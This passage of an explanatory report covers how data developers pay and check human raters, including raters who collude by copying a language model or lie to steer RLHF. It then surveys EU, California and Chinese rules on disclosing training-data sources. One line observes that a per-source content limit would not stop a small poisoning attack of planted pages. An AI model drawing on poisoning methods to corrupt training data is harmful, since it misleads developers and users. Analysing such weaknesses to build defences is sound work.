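But raters can defeat the formula by colluding, even if they have never met. Suppose two raters copy the same language model, which labels 74 per cent of the answers safe. They agree on every question, and their answers to different questions match 61.5 per cent of the time, so each earns $38.50, about six times what honest raters earn.

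Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose that the developer also get the model's answers and compare only questions on which the model gave the same answer. Within such a group, raters who copy the model agree on different questions exactly as often as on the same one, so they earn nothing. Honest raters would still earn about $5.40 in this example if the model is as accurate as they are and makes independent mistakes.

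The researchers tested their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels and five kinds of language model, then simulated the cheating. Their method was the most robust of those they compared when only some raters cheated. It can detect people who copy a model or click at random on some questions. It is less reliable against someone who forms an opinion and then deliberately mixes it with the model's answer, or who uses a model very different from the developer's.

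The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), asks raters for their own answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and also answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

answer score = log(actual share / typical predicted share)

"Typical" here means the geometric average. If 40 per cent of raters prefer the gentler letter but the typical prediction was 25 per cent, that answer scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The more popular answer scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. A minority answer can therefore score higher than the majority's, which makes the method attractive for matters of taste.

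Prelec's method relies on people who hold an opinion expecting it to be more common than other people do. An honest rater should therefore expect others to underestimate how common their answer is. Prelec showed that, in a large group and under certain assumptions about people's beliefs, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. A coordinated group could still all give one answer while predicting that it would be rare, although their bad predictions would lower their scores.

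### What if a rater lies to change the model?

Payments may not work on raters who care more about the finished model than about the money. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to get a model that suits them. It calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by lying, whatever the other raters do.

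Some existing RLHF methods are provably not strategyproof. In the worst case, dishonest preference data from a single rater can produce a model that serves the group very badly.

A fully strategyproof method, meaning one that no rater can manipulate, can produce a much worse model than the best possible one. With k raters, the worst-case result gives the group at most 1/k of the benefit of the best model, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies here that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. Because this limit describes the worst case, a given group of ten may lose less than nine-tenths of the benefit.

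The researchers avoid this result by assuming more about the problem. Each rater's hidden score has to be a weighted sum of known features, such as an answer's length and warmth, and the developer has to be able to adjust each feature independently. Their method then has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, allowing for those margins.
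3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians.

A median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five raters weight warmth at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, the average is 4.6 and the median is 4. If the last rater says 20 instead of 9, the average rises to 6.8 but the median is still 4.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate the weights. Quadrupling the number of comparisons each rater answers halves the limit on what a rater can gain by lying, provided that each rater's comparisons cover a wide enough range of possible behaviour. Adding raters can bring the result closer to the best model, but one part of the error bound grows with the number of raters. If that number doubles, each rater has to answer four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

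The median can also be less faithful to people's preferences because it ignores how strongly they feel. Suppose three raters slightly prefer short answers, with a weight of −1 on length, and two strongly prefer long ones, with a weight of +5. The average is +1.4, so long answers would benefit the group more overall, but the median is −1, so the method chooses short ones. Adding more raters in the same proportions wouldn't fix this, so the proof that the method approaches the best model needs further restrictions on the raters' preferences.

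The assumption that features are independent is also hard to meet with a language model, because shortening an answer often removes information that a rater wanted.

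## What do laws and official standards require?

Laws on training data mostly require developers to record or publish where the data came from. None of the main ones requires developers to grade how accurate a source is. China comes closest, because its standards tell developers to test each source and reject it if too much of its content is unlawful. China also has the most detailed rules on raters.

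### What does the European Union ask for?

The EU's AI Act has two main sets of rules on training data, one of which covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers' data management to cover the data's origin, collection, labelling and cleaning. The datasets must be relevant, representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". An explanatory passage in the act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, extends this standard to labels.

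A plain-language summary on the Commission's page omits "to the best extent possible" and calls for developers to use error-free data. Hardly any large dataset could meet that standard, but the summary isn't legally binding.

Article 10 doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even when Article 10 applies, developers will be able to choose how they look for errors and won't have to grade their sources.

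The other set of rules covers general-purpose models, including large language models. Under Article 53, developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. This applies to models released in the EU since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the details:

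- **Public datasets:** name each one that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- **Crawled websites:** list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **Licensed data:** state whether there are commercial licences, and for what types of data.
- **Synthetic data:** name the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and give some information about any others.
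- **Human labels and feedback:** describe them in a few words.

Developers have to report only which of three ranges the total amount of each type of data falls into, and they don't have to disclose how much each source contributed. The highest range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so K2-Horizon's 22 trillion and a collection ten times larger would both fall in it.

The list of domains would be the most useful part for anyone grading sources, because they could look up each site in a set of expert ratings. A few large domains can supply most of a web collection, as they did in the replica of GPT-2's training set, so a list of the top 10 per cent of domains would probably cover most of the text.

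But the template treats a snapshot of Common Crawl as a public dataset, and the list covers only websites that the developer crawled or had crawled on its behalf. A developer could therefore take most of its web text from Common Crawl and disclose one name instead of thousands of domains.

### What have developers disclosed?

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one public dataset, Common Crawl. The template calls for a list of crawled domains, but OpenAI describes types of site instead, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", so readers can't identify the individual sites from these descriptions and look up their track records.

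OpenAI also gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data, more than two years before the company was founded. So at least some of the data probably came from someone else's crawl, but the summary doesn't identify whose. The section on synthetic data is more informative because it names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, though it also mentions unnamed internal and third-party models.

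Providers often describe their training data vaguely. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, so outsiders couldn't tell which snapshot to examine.

Summaries are at least becoming more common. The group's researchers found only five in January 2026, one of which wasn't labelled as a public summary. They had found 39 by 7 August, shortly after enforcement began. By early December, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, they had found 80, and another 46 models appeared to have none.

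*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Its method has 242 questions, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. It averages the scores, giving more weight to important questions, and converts the result to a letter grade. The table shows some results from the December list.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
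|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

These grades rate how well developers document their training data, so a developer could earn an A+ by clearly listing its sources even if they were all hoax sites. Bria 3.2 got an A for usefulness in the original assessment partly because it used only licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. Blankvoort and colleagues recorded no disagreements between the two evaluators, but the second evaluator checked the first one's scores instead of grading each summary independently. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent sets of scores would have been.

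California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the rough number of data points and the collection dates. They must also disclose whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether anyone cleaned or modified the data, and whether they used synthetic data.

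California's AB 2013 requires more kinds of information than the EU template, but it has no equivalent to the template's rule on the top 10 per cent of domains. It also doesn't require anyone to assess whether a source is accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with short statements that mostly describe broad categories of data. xAI sued California just before the law took effect, arguing that the law would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

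### China's 5 per cent rule

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published its security requirements for generative AI services, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but developers have to pass a security assessment before they offer many public services, and these requirements show them what to assess. In the 2024 version, the checks on data work like this:

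1. Assess a source before collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal or unhealthy", don't collect it.
2. Check the source again after collection, with the same limit. If it fails, don't use it for training.
3. Keep a record of origin, such as a licence for an open dataset, a contract for a purchased one or a log for crawled pages.
4. Filter the data with keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
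5. Test the whole collection. People check at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96 per cent must pass. Software checks at least 10 per cent of the collection, and at least 98 per cent of those items must pass.

Suppose a developer checks 200 random pages from a forum, finds that 12 (6 per cent) break the rules, and rejects the forum for exceeding the limit on such pages. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 10 per cent, so the forum's true rate could easily be below the limit.

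The 2024 version doesn't set a sample size for individual sources, although the size greatly affects how often a source is wrongly accepted or rejected. With a sample of 200 pages, a forum whose true rate is 4 per cent will be wrongly rejected about 18 per cent of the time, and one whose true rate is 8 per cent will be wrongly accepted about 7 per cent of the time. With 2,000 pages, the chance of wrongly rejecting the first forum falls to about 1 per cent.

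Testing each source can catch problems that the final test would miss. Suppose one website supplies 1 per cent of an otherwise clean collection, and everything on it is illegal. A random sample of 4,000 items would contain about 40 from that website, so the collection would score about 99 per cent and pass, but the website would fail if tested separately.

This is a source grade, since it uses a sample of a source's content to decide how to treat all of it. But it has only two values and mostly measures whether content is acceptable to the authorities. The prohibited categories include threats to national unity, obscenity, and rumours that disturb economic or social order. An accurate report on a forbidden political subject could therefore count against its source, but a false claim that grapes are safe for dogs probably would not.

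The rule would not stop a small poisoning attack either. Even if all 250 planted pages on the million-page website were illegal, the rate would be only one two-hundredth of the limit.

### Does anyone require sources to be accurate?

China's binding rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to take effective measures to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. The rules don't set a minimum for any of these qualities or specify how to measure them.

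Annex XI of the EU's AI Act comes close to requiring source grades. It lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep for regulators, including the provenance of the data, how the developer obtained and selected them, and any measures to detect unsuitable sources. Grading sources would be a good way to meet this requirement, but a simple blocklist might also be enough. Developers of open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

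In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on AI data security. They advise developers to use reliable data, from authoritative sources where possible, and to keep a signed record of where the data came from and how it has changed. They also warn that a web page may change after someone has chosen it for a dataset. The advice on provenance and tampering is sensible, but it is voluntary, and the agencies don't explain how to tell whether a source is authoritative.

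The ISO/IEC 5259 series, a set of voluntary international standards on data quality for machine learning, is the most useful for measurement. Part 2 lists qualities that a developer can measure, including accuracy, credibility and traceability. It builds on an older standard, ISO/IEC 25024, which has separate measures for the credibility of data values and of their source, and these together come close to a two-part grade.

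But ISO leaves the developer to decide which measures to use and what score is good enough. Credibility in these standards also depends on what users regard as true and believable, which can just mean reputation. A developer who used both measures would have to avoid counting a source's reputation twice.

### What are the rules for raters?

The Chinese standard TC260-003 requires developers to train raters in the task's rules and tools, test them, and allow only those who pass to do the work. Developers must also retrain and retest raters regularly, and suspend or revoke their qualification when necessary.

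Nobody may both label and review data in the same task. At least one reviewer must approve every label that concerns safety. For labels meant to improve the model's general abilities, the developer must check a sample from each batch and redo inaccurate work. A separate national standard on the security of data labelling, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect at the same time as GB/T 45654-2025.

Separating the roles stops raters from approving their own mistakes. But a reviewer who sees the original label may accept it out of habit, so the approval isn't the same as a second independent label. These rules don't require several labels for the same item, which the Dawid-Skene method needs, and they don't set a minimum accuracy for raters.

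TC260-003 requires developers to give raters enough time for each task. A similar rule could help the American data workers who complained of rushed tasks in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, if it were enforced.

European rules are much vaguer. Article 10 treats labelling as part of data governance but doesn't mention training or testing raters. The template for general-purpose models puts human feedback under "other sources of data", along with digitised books and pictures. OpenAI wrote two sentences in this section about data created by the company, its vendors and "experienced professionals". Readers can't tell how many raters there were, how the company checked their credentials or how often they were wrong.

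California requires developers of labelled datasets to describe the types of labels, but not the people who supplied them. Part 4 of ISO/IEC 5259 gives guidance on how to organise labelling, but adopting it is voluntary.

### Can anyone outside the company check?

The table compares the requirements and the outsiders who can check whether a developer has met them.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Record of origin | Test of sources | Check on raters | Outside check |
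|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 10 | Starts in 2027 or 2028 | Yes | No fixed test | Labelling covered in general terms | Authorities can demand the datasets |
| EU, Article 53 and Annex XI | In force | Yes, partly public | Developer describes its own measures | Short public description | AI Office can demand documents |
| California, AB 2013 | In force | Yes, public summary | None | None | Public can read the summary |
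| China, TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | National standard since November 2025 | Yes | At most 5 per cent illegal or unhealthy content | Training, tests and review | Regulators can demand an explanation |
| NSA, CISA and partners | Voluntary | Recommended | "Authoritative" sources, undefined | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Voluntary | Recommended | Optional measures of credibility | Guidance on labelling | An auditor, if the developer hires one |

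The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce Article 53 since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries or taken part in informal talks, and that developers of advanced models received requests about safety. It dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in dealings with the office, so he was in a good position to know.

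Companies that don't comply risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also evaluate the model if the documents aren't sufficient. But the European Commission says the office won't check whether a developer used specific content for training. A blank list of domains is therefore easier to penalise than a list that omits one domain.

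California's law doesn't name a regulator or set its own penalty. In China, regulators can require a developer to explain the source, size and type of its training data and its labelling rules, but the public can't see the answers.

National authorities in Europe will be able to demand the training datasets of high-risk systems, which is the strongest access to the data that these laws provide. They could take their own sample and check it for errors, which no public summary allows. They would still have to trust that the company had handed over everything it used. The protocol by Choi and colleagues was designed to test whether a company has done so, but none of these laws requires it. An employee who knows that data are missing can report it through the Commission's whistleblower tool.
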